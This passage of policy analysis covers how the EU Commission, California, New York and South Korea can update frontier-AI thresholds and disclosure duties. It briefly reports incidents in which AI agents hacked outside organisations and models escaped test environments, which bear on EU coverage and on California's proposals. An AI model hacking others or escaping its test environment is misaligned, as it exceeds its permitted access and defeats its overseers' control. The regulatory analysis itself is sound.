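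Article 53(5) is narrower. It lets the Commission "detail measurement and calculation methodologies" for Annex XI, and it singles out the items on training compute and energy. A company can estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed that it actually achieved. Take 5,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, running for 60 days at 40% of peak speed:

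5,000 × (5.18 × 10^6 seconds) × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

At 35% of peak speed the total is 9.1 × 10^24, which is below the systemic-risk threshold, while the first figure is above it. The way a company measures utilisation can therefore determine which tier its model belongs to. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let the provider choose the method and accept an error margin of 30%, which is wide enough to cover both results.

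A delegated act could prescribe a single method for calculating training compute. It would formally apply only to the Annex XI documentation, not to the Article 51 threshold. But a company that had documented 1.04 × 10^25 floating-point operations could hardly use a smaller figure when deciding whether to notify.

#### High-risk systems

Article 11(3) covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not general-purpose models as such. It lets the Commission amend the documentation list in Annex IV so that the list contains everything needed to assess whether a system complies with the Act. This test is stricter than the one in Article 53(6), and a question that only helped officials follow the market would probably fail it.

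The Commission has little basis yet for using this power. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, sets the documentation duties for high-risk systems to start in December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It is hard to tell what Annex IV lacks until companies have compiled these files and authorities have read them. The regulation also requires the Commission to draw up a simplified form for smaller companies, which it can do without a delegated act.

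The Commission does not appear to have used any of these powers over the annexes by early December 2026.

### Designating a single model

The European Commission can place an individual model in the systemic-risk tier by designating it, under the procedure set out in the Commission's *Article 52*. Designation covers two situations. In the first, a provider should have notified the Commission but did not. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, which reproduces the legislators' explanation, adds models whose capabilities nobody had recognised earlier. In the second, a model falls outside the ordinary test, but the Commission concludes that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models that meet the test.

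For the second kind, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists them, including the model's number of parameters, the quality or size of its data set, and its training compute. They also include the kinds of input and output the model handles (such as biological sequences), its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and its number of users. The annex does not assign weights to the criteria or set a minimum score. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations might qualify because it runs long tasks unaided, or because thousands of European businesses depend on it.

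The criteria are broad enough for the Commission to designate an unusual model without amending Annex XIII. An amendment would be more useful for making designations predictable. For example, the Commission could specify which benchmarks count and what score suggests equivalence, so that companies could check their own models. It is less clear whether "specifying and updating the criteria" also covers adding a new criterion, though "updating" would mean little if it didn't.

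#### Who starts the process

The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", which is a formal warning with reasons from the scientific panel of independent experts who advise on enforcement. An alert does not oblige the Commission to designate anything. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the experts took up their appointments in June 2026. The duties for general-purpose models had begun in August 2025, so for about ten months nobody could send an alert, and the Commission could designate only on its own initiative.

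A lack of evidence may be the main obstacle. Providers that must prepare technical documentation have to include the results of their model's evaluation, but only those whose models are already in the systemic-risk tier must describe in detail how they did the evaluation (Annex XI, Section 2). For a model below the threshold, officials may have to supplement less detailed documentation with public benchmarks and their own tests. The provider of an open model may not have to prepare this documentation at all.

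#### How a provider can contest it

A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold can argue in its notification that the model is an exception, but doing so does not suspend its obligations. The European Commission explains in its published answers that if it rejects the arguments, the obligations apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If it accepts them, the obligations end when it informs the provider.

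The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles people and companies to be heard before an authority takes an individual measure against them. This right covers a provider that faces designation under Annex XIII, even though Article 52 sets out no hearing. In practice the Commission would have to send the provider its reasoning and wait for a reply. After the decision, the provider can sue in the General Court or ask for a reassessment.

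A provider must wait at least six months after its model is designated to request a reassessment, and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. A provider whose model was designated on 1 March could ask from 1 September, perhaps because several stronger models had appeared over the summer. The Commission has to consider the request but may decline to reopen the case. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. These rules allow designations to be revisited as other models improve, although six months is a long time for a company that believes its model has already fallen behind.

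Designation can be quick because no minimum period applies, but how well it works is untested. In late November 2026, the Commission described the panel's activities. It said the experts had contributed questions to its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not mention any alert or designation.

### What guidelines can do

Guidelines are the quickest general tool, because the Commission can publish them without a vote in Parliament, the Council or a committee.

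Commission guidelines can affect which models count as general-purpose under the Act, which defines such models by their generality and gives no compute figure. From 22 April to 22 May 2025, the Commission consulted on an indicative threshold of 10^22 FLOP. In July, about three months after the consultation opened, it published guidelines that raised the threshold to 10^23. A model now probably counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds that figure and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

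Consider a model with one billion parameters, trained on five trillion tokens:

6 × 10^9 × (5 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^22 FLOP

The model is above the threshold proposed in the consultation but below the one in the guidelines. If the threshold alone determined whether the obligations applied, its developer would have had to provide documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary under the consultation's version, but none of these under the guidelines. A tenfold change to the systemic-risk threshold would need a delegated act.

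The Commission also used the guidelines to set a threshold that isn't in the Act. A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^24 operations, a company could use up to 10^24 to adapt it without taking on a provider's duties.

Neither number binds a court, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also says the 10^23 line allows exceptions in both directions. But the guidelines do restrict the Commission. In Dansk Rørindustri, a 2005 case about fines for a cartel of pipe makers, the Court of Justice held that when the Commission publishes rules for its own conduct, it limits its discretion and cannot depart from them if doing so would breach principles such as equal treatment.

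This makes guidelines more dependable for loosening the rules than for tightening them. If the Commission tries to fine a developer for following a generous reading in the guidelines, the developer has a good defence. But a developer can challenge a strict reading in court, where the judges will interpret the Act and need not defer to the guidelines.

The wording of the Act also limits how far the Commission can interpret it. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The duties fall on companies that place a model on the market. In the Commission's reading, this includes internal use that is essential to a service for others or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A model still under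 test might meet neither condition. The Commission could publish a broader interpretation within weeks, but a court will disregard it if the words of the Act don't support it. Amending Annex XI would not help either, because adding to the file's required contents does not extend the duty to companies that don't have to produce the file.

### The Code of Practice and the rules that could replace it

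The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how a company can meet its duties under Articles 53 and 55. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) describes it as a non-binding document that independent experts drafted at the Commission's request. The experts missed the deadline of 2 May 2025 and finished in July.

The Code is voluntary, but providers may use it to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither the Code nor such a standard has to show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. The Code therefore affects even companies that never signed it, because officials will tend to compare their arrangements with it. It also covers Article 55, which no delegated act can change.

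#### Revising the Code

The Act's only sentence on revising codes is in Article 56(8), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces. It requires the AI Office to promote and support updates where appropriate, in particular as standards emerge, but sets no date or procedure. A revision would presumably follow the same steps as the first version: experts prepare drafts, companies and others comment, and the Commission assesses whether the result is adequate. Neither Parliament nor the Council has a veto.

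A signatory that dislikes a new commitment can decline to sign the new version of the Code, and then it needs only to persuade the Commission that its own method is good enough. This limits how far a revision can tighten the Code, especially for the commitments that companies find most expensive.

Explaining the Code's existing text is easier than changing it. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on Commitment 8, under which companies decide who inside the firm is responsible for systemic risk. The report interprets the commitment's wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist. It gives signatories a much fuller account of what "clear responsibilities" might mean without changing the Code. The report is not binding, so a company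 can ignore the checklist if it can defend its own reading.

#### The power to give a code general validity

Until July 2026, Article 56(6) also let the Commission approve a code by implementing act and "give it a general validity within the Union", according to the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Legislators never defined "general validity". It might have extended the Code to companies that had not signed it, or only confirmed that signatories could rely on it in every member state.

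The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to formally approve codes before anyone had to settle the question. Parliament and the Council explained in its recitals that formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and grant no presumption of conformity. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result. Providers can still rely on a code found adequate, but the Commission has lost what looked like the most direct way to make a voluntary code apply generally.

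#### Common rules

The route that remains is Article 56(9). It let the Commission adopt common rules by implementing act in either of two cases: if nobody could finish a code by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. The experts met that date, so only a finding of inadequacy can now open the way. (Legislators left this paragraph alone in 2026, and it still assigns the finding to the AI Office, while the new paragraph 6 assigns the assessment to the Commission. This makes no legal difference, since the Act treats the two as the same.)

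Common rules would be binding, would apply to companies outside the Code, and could cover incident reports and risk assessments as well as documentation. A committee of member-state representatives would vote on them under the examination procedure, and the Commission could not adopt the act as drafted if a qualified majority voted against it. Parliament can complain that the Commission has exceeded its powers, but it cannot veto the act, and there is no three-month wait.

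This power is weaker than it looks because the Commission would first have to declare inadequate a code that it had helped to create and that companies had spent money implementing. The declaration would also leave signatories without their main way of showing compliance until the common rules arrived. The Commission might still make that declaration if new models rendered the Code's methods obsolete, and its duty to monitor codes regularly supports the view that it can change its assessment later.

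The treaty also limits implementing acts, which can only give effect to duties that already exist. The Court of Justice held in Parliament v Commission (C-65/13) in 2014 that such an act may neither amend nor supplement the law, even in its non-essential parts. Common rules could therefore specify what a serious-incident report contains and how soon "without undue delay" is, but not require reports on anything other than serious incidents.

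### Access to the models themselves

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand information from a model's provider, and Article 92 lets it test the model. An implementing regulation of 20 July 2026 sets out how testing and the later stages of a case work.

The Act mentions access through programming interfaces, "further appropriate technical means and tools", and source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. Officials can ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and for more if the evaluation requires it. They can also have the provider switch off logging so that it can't see what they are testing. Another article provides for information to reach the Commission in real time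 or close to it, by a method and for a period that the Commission sets.

PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* notes that the draft creates no new substantive obligations. That is formally correct, and the treaty's limits on implementing acts require it. But in practice, a provider that had expected to supply an interface and some source code now knows that officials may want to work inside its systems. Article 92's general wording probably allows this.

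The regulation's provision on interim measures is more open to legal challenge. It allows the Commission to order urgent measures before opening a case, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, but it does not mention interim orders. A company that received such an order could argue that the Commission had supplemented the law.

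*Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in early December 2025 that the procedures were being drafted and that national officials would discuss them on 15 December. The committee later gave its opinion, and the regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's power to fine began.

In August 2026 the Commission demanded information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described this as the first use of the Commission's new enforcement powers. The Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and on 6 December Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could begin that month, with possible fines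 of up to 3% of yearly sales.

Officials can use a request of this kind to get information that no annex mentions, even soon after an incident. But it binds only the company that receives it, and officials have to know what to ask. If they want the same facts from every developer each year, they need a general rule.

### The delegated powers that legislators added in 2026

The Digital Omnibus gave the Commission two new delegated powers under the AI Act, both running for five years from 27 July 2026. Neither changes what developers of general-purpose models must disclose.

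Article 30(2) concerns notified bodies, the organisations that check some high-risk systems before sale. A new Annex XIV lists codes for the kinds of AI that each body is competent to assess. For example, a body checking an AI agent inside a medical device would need the code for medical devices and probably also the code for emerging technologies, which expressly includes agentic AI. If agents become common enough to need specialist assessors, the Commission can give them their own code. The codes affect disclosure only indirectly, by determining which bodies may assess a manufacturer's documentation.

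Article 2(13) matters more for disclosure. Some products, including medical devices and lifts, already fall under EU safety laws that require technical files and risk assessments. Where such a law protects people at least as well as the AI Act, the Commission may limit the Act's overlapping duties, including those on technical documentation, record-keeping and information for users. A maker of AI-based scanners might then keep one file under medical-device law instead of two.

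The Commission can use this power to limit duties but not to add them, and a limitation must not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. A delegated act that removed a documentation duty with no real equivalent in product law would therefore be open to challenge.

They also set the deadline of 2 August 2027, while the power over the compute threshold in Article 51(3) has no deadline. They did so because the duties for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, and manufacturers need to know beforehand which ones will apply. If the Commission adopted an act on the last permitted day, the objection period would end in November 2027, or in February 2028 if extended, leaving manufacturers at least about six months to prepare.

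## California's yearly review of definitions under SB 53

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year but gives it no power to change them. The European Commission, by contrast, can change its compute threshold but has no deadline for considering whether to do so.

### What the Department must review

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department to assess recent evidence and recommend to the Legislature whether and how to update three definitions, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It also gives an aim for each definition.

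| Term | Definition in December 2026 | What an updated definition should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning | Foundation models at the frontier of AI development |
| Frontier developer | A person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Developers of frontier models who are themselves at the frontier |
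| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates | Well-resourced frontier developers |

The 10^26 threshold stays in place until the Legislature passes a bill to change it, and if legislators ignore the report, the Department can only write another one a year later. The review also covers only who is subject to the law. Section 22757.14 does not require the Department to consider whether developers should disclose more, or sooner.

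The aims in the last column mostly point towards a higher threshold, because they tie each definition to a frontier that rises as training runs grow. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for an 11 September hearing, mentions more efficient training as a reason to lower the threshold. The Department could take this into account, because its recommendations must serve the law's purposes, which include managing catastrophic risk. But the wording about the frontier makes a lower threshold harder to justify.

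The definition of a frontier developer is also defective, because a company that meets it can never leave the category. A company that trained one model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 2025 and has built only small ones since would still count, because it "has trained" a frontier model. The practical burden is light, since most duties arise only when a developer releases a new frontier model, but the law's whistleblower rules would continue to apply. The Department could recommend a time limit.

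#### The five factors

The Department must take into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations on catastrophic risk
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- how early a person can tell, before training or deploying a model, whether the definition will cover them
- how complex it is to work that out
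- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer

The committee wrote that the Department may recommend definitions based on what models can do, instead of on compute or revenue alone. The preference for early and simple answers makes that difficult, because a developer knows a model's planned compute before training but not its test results. Compute is harder for outsiders to verify than revenue, at least for companies that publish accounts. Epoch AI's estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model that outsiders estimate at 1.5 × 10^26 operations may be below the threshold.

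The Department "shall align with a definition adopted in a federal law or regulation" as far as that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. If Congress passed a law on catastrophic AI risk that covered only models above 10^27 operations, the Department would have to recommend that threshold to the Legislature unless it could explain why the figure would defeat the purpose of the state law. The Legislature could still reject the recommendation. A bill pending in Congress does not trigger the duty, and neither does federal guidance, which the Department only has to consider.

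### The first review

The California Department of Technology held a public consultation in the first half of 2026. Anyone could respond through an online form, which had a section for each of the three definitions. The Department committed to reviewing only responses that arrived before 1 June. It also announced information sessions on how to submit comments and told respondents that it might publish their answers under their names.

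No draft or final report appears to have become public by early December 2026, but the first is not due until 1 January 2027. California's register of reports that agencies must submit to the Legislature has an entry for this one, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, which listed a due date every January until 2039 and no filings as of August. Section 22757.14 sets no penalty for a late report and does not require the Department to publish a draft, so companies may first see the recommendations when legislators do.

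From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report to the Legislature each year on the safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from whistleblowers. The Department could use these summaries to judge whether the law covers the right companies, but its first recommendations are due just as the summaries begin, so it cannot draw on them until its second review, in 2028.

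The early choice of which companies SB 53 covers may matter more than later revisions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on implementing the law, counts that choice among the early decisions that will shape for years how California manages AI risks.

### How California gave up a stronger power

California has twice come close to letting an official change the threshold. The first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute figure every year by regulation. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, a new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the regulations before they took effect. The agency could have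 changed the $100 million figure only to adjust for inflation, so it could not have extended the law to dangerous models that cost less to train.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be equally dangerous, and wrote that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". The updating clause was meant to do that, but because the cost threshold was fixed, it could not have extended the bill to the smaller models he was concerned about.

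On 9 July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was turning SB 53 into a disclosure law based on the advice of the expert group Newsom had convened after the veto. This version gave the Attorney General the power to revise the definition of "large developer" every year, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 16 July. Until 2027, the term would mean anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. After that, it would mean whatever the Attorney General's regulations specified, or keep its original definition if there were no regulations.

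The power was much better suited to loosening the rules than to tightening them, because the Attorney General could not use it to cover developers who were less well resourced or significantly behind the frontier. If such developers seemed to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to promptly send the Legislature a proposal and wait for a new law.

Amendments in early September replaced the power with yearly advice from the Department. According to the committee's September analysis, this was one of several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Others dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies,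 opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless it was amended. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened the law.

Supporters of the Attorney General's power wanted the law to keep up with technological change. A reasonable objection was that the Attorney General enforces SB 53 in court, so the same official would have decided which companies the law covered and then sued them for breaking it. An elected prosecutor might also be tempted to change the definition to target an unpopular company. The committee described the Department's consultation partly as a way to give developers clarity about their obligations if the Legislature changes the definitions.

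But companies may also have lost from the change, because the Attorney General would most likely have used the power to raise the threshold as training runs grew, releasing some of them from the law. Raising it now requires a bill. The amendments kept the five factors almost word for word, but made one addition that favours companies. The Attorney General only had to consider federal thresholds, while the Department has to align with a federal definition where it can.

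### From a recommendation to a law

Suppose the Department sends its report on 1 January 2027 and recommends raising the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations. A legislator introduces a bill in February, shortly before the usual deadline for new bills, and committees in both houses consider it during the spring and summer. In odd-numbered years the session normally ends in mid-September, and the governor then has 30 days to sign or veto the remaining bills. If the governor signs in early October, the new definition takes effect on 1 January 2028. The schedule is slightly earlier in even-numbered years. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that the 2026 session ended on 31 August and the signing deadline was 30 September.

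That is a year after the recommendation and 19 months after the Department stopped taking comments. If the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year, then over those 19 months they grow by a factor of

4.6^(19/12) ≈ 11

so a tenfold increase in the threshold would roughly restore the position at the time of the consultation. If the bill stalled, legislators could take it up again in 2028, but the change would then normally wait until January 2029.

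The California constitution allows a faster route through an urgency statute, which takes effect as soon as it becomes law. Passing one requires two-thirds of the members of each house (27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members), and the bill must explain why the public peace, health or safety requires immediate action. Legislators normally have to wait 30 days after a bill's introduction before acting on it. The new Legislature first meets on 7 December 2026, so an urgency bill introduced that day could, with broad support, become law in February 2027. This route is easier to use for tightening the definitions than for loosening them, because it would be hard to argue that public safety requires immediately exempting several companies from a safety law.

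It is hard to judge whether two-thirds would vote for a tighter definition. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none, but that was before Wiener added the disclosure duties.

#### The proposals of November 2026

In 2027, legislators will have a larger AI package to consider from outside the yearly review. On 18 November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the recommendations of a separate report by the Government Operations Agency, written with advice from four outside experts. The report proposes that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline safety standards for all AI developers. It also recommends independent testing throughout a model's development, broader incident reporting, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Hashim,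 Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to work with the Legislature on these recommendations from January.

None of this is law, but it makes a bill amending SB 53 more likely in 2027, and that bill could include the Department's definitions. It also gives some support to the view that legislation can keep up. Legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53 in September 2025, but within about a year they had passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. The governor then proposed mandatory oversight in response to a series of incidents in which models escaped from test environments, without a statutory review to prompt him.

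### What can change without a bill

SB 53 lets companies write some of the requirements they must meet. A large frontier developer must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" describing how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk. It must review the framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

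In effect, the company can update its own obligations. Suppose its framework says outside experts will test any model that scores above 60% on a biology benchmark. By 2027 every new model scores above 90%, so the company replaces the benchmark with a harder one. Once it publishes the change and its reasons, the Attorney General can enforce the new commitment. The whole process can be finished within days.

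The company can just as easily loosen its commitments. The law requires it to describe how it uses outside assessors but does not set a minimum amount of outside testing, so the company could remove that step from the framework and publish a justification. The main restraints are publicity and the ban on materially false or misleading statements. A framework must also describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, so a new standard can change many frameworks at once, though each company decides how far to follow it.

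The state's own power to make rules is narrower. The Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's incident-reporting rules, but only if it is equivalent or stricter and is intended to address catastrophic risk. A developer that wants to follow the federal standard instead must tell the Office, and failing to meet that standard then counts as a violation of SB 53. If the federal standard later becomes too weak, the Office must revoke the regulation that accepted it.

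The Office can therefore spare companies from reporting the same incident twice, but it cannot use this power to add a type of incident or shorten the 15-day deadline. The committee thought the provision might lay the groundwork for a national reporting standard.

### Free speech and compelled disclosure

The First Amendment limits how far even the Legislature can tighten disclosure rules, because it restricts laws that force people or companies to speak as well as laws that silence them. Courts are lenient when a state requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its products or services, a standard set by Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel, a 1985 Supreme Court case on lawyers' advertisements. For most other compelled speech, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling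 interest. States rarely meet that test.

In September 2024, California lost a case of this kind over AB 587, a state law that required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that these reports were non-commercial speech and that the requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny because it went further than the state's interest in transparency justified. The judges were concerned that companies had to take a public position on politically contested categories. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

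The first court test of an AI disclosure law went better for the state, though not decisively. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data sets. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused to do so on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces part of his decision. LawAI, a research organisation, points out that the judge still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argued that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. The court does not appear to have ruled on the appeal by early December.

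A Ninth Circuit ruling on climate reporting suggests which disclosure requirements the court may allow. In November 2026 it let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. But it temporarily blocked the requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. Companies can measure the fuel they burn, but they need predictions and judgement to describe how climate change might affect their finances.

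SB 53 requires developers to disclose both plain facts, such as a model's release date and supported languages, and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments. The summaries are more like the climate-risk report, and a company could argue that the state is making it discuss a controversial subject. California has a decent answer, because SB 53 lets each developer choose its own methods and describe them in its own words. The July 2025 version of the bill was more vulnerable to this argument, because it would have required a developer to publish its reasons for releasing a model whose release would pose a catastrophic risk.

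The Department's review carries less constitutional risk than a change of this kind, since new definitions would not alter what companies have to disclose. But if legislators used new definitions to extend the law to many small developers with little connection to catastrophic risk, the state would find it harder to show in court that the law was narrowly tailored.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

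Congress can preempt, or override, state AI laws, and a broad enough federal law would make the Department's review pointless. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order in which he instructed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money.

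The order did not repeal any state law. A president cannot do so alone, and a federal agency can displace state law only under authority Congress has given it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in late November that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group that has contested each federal move since the order, takes this position. The order did not much deter states. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found six months after the order that states were increasingly regulating AI, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how New York and Illinois had also enacted laws on frontier models by October.

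Bills in Congress differ on how much they would leave to the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Depending on which laws it covered, a three-year preemption could block an update to SB 53 for longer than the Legislature would need to pass one. Hashim and colleagues wrote that a revised FRONTIER Act, which Trahan outlined in November, would set a federal floor, which states can normally exceed. They thought federal legislation was unlikely but possible within the next few months. Congress had passed no general override of state AI laws by early December 2026.

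A federal floor could still influence California's threshold through section 22757.14. If the federal act defined frontier developers more narrowly than SB 53 does, California could keep its broader definition, but the Department would have to recommend the federal one unless it was inconsistent with the purposes of the state law. Legislators who wanted to keep the broader definition would then have to reject the Department's recommendation.

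## Rulemaking by agencies in New York and South Korea

New York based most of its AI disclosure law on California's, but it lets a state office make binding rules, whereas California only asks an agency for advice. The office can add to what developers must report but cannot change the compute threshold. South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the threshold figure for the president to set by decree.

### How New York's law changed between 2025 and 2026

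The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Hunton, this version applied to companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models. A frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing to train. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, a smaller model also counted if a developer trained it using a frontier model or its output, it had similar capabilities, and its computing cost exceeded $5 million.

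Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025. According to the law firm Davis Polk, she did so on condition that legislators pass amendments they had already agreed with her. She objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York governors often sign bills on such terms, and the follow-up law usually makes small corrections. In this case, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, repeals the whole article enacted in 2025 and replaces it with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

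The amended RAISE Act uses California's definitions of frontier developers and large frontier developers, and its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

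Legislators dropped the cost tests and the clause on smaller models trained from larger ones. Under the 2025 version, a developer that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models and then spent $6 million distilling one into a small model would have had duties for the small model too. The final law covers the small model only if its own training used more than 10^26 operations, which $6 million would not buy.

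MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that developers will now send their reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, instead of to the Attorney General. Hochul named it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT.

### What the office can change

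Section 1429 of the amended law lets the office adopt rules to implement the law "as needed". The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. Legislators gave examples, including requiring developers to provide information after a critical safety incident and to send the office their safety frameworks, which they otherwise only have to publish.

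| Part of the law | Can the office change it by rule? |
|---|---|
| Compute threshold of 10^26 | No, but it can explain how to count |
| Revenue threshold of $500 million | No |
| Definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident | No, but it can interpret them |
| 72-hour deadline for incident reports | No |
| What developers report or publish | It can add items but not remove those in the law |
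| Contents of the registration statement that large developers file | Yes, beyond a minimum list in the law |
| Federal rules that developers may follow instead of the state's incident-reporting duty | Yes, if the federal rules are substantially equivalent or stricter |

An agency cannot contradict the statute it applies, so only the legislature can change the 10^26-operation threshold. The office still has some influence over which developers exceed it. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on a training run and another 2 × 10^25 on generating synthetic data for that run. Like SB 53, the RAISE Act counts the original run and later modifications of the model, but it does not mention synthetic data. If the office adopted a rule counting data generation as part of the run, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the developer would be covered, though a court could reject that reading.

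"May consider" is better read as letting the office impose new requirements, because the phrase appears in a section headed "Rulemaking authority" and an agency doesn't need statutory authority just to think about something. But the phrase is oddly weak for a grant of power, and a developer could argue that it only lets the office think about new requirements and perhaps recommend them.

The limits of the office's power are less clear. In Boreali v. Axelrod, a 1987 case, New York's highest court struck down statewide restrictions on indoor smoking because a health council had made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature. In 2014, the same court struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks for the same reason. A rule that required developers to submit their frameworks would be safe, since the statute mentions it. A rule that made them publish the results of every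 internal safety test would be more open to challenge, because the office would be weighing secrecy and cost against safety with little guidance from legislators. A rule that restored the clause on distilled models would almost certainly fail, since it would contradict the definition of a frontier model and undo a choice that legislators had just made.

The law's penalties also limit what new rules can achieve. Section 1427 lets the Attorney General seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but it refers only to large frontier developers. If the office required an extra report from smaller developers, it would have few ways to make them comply.

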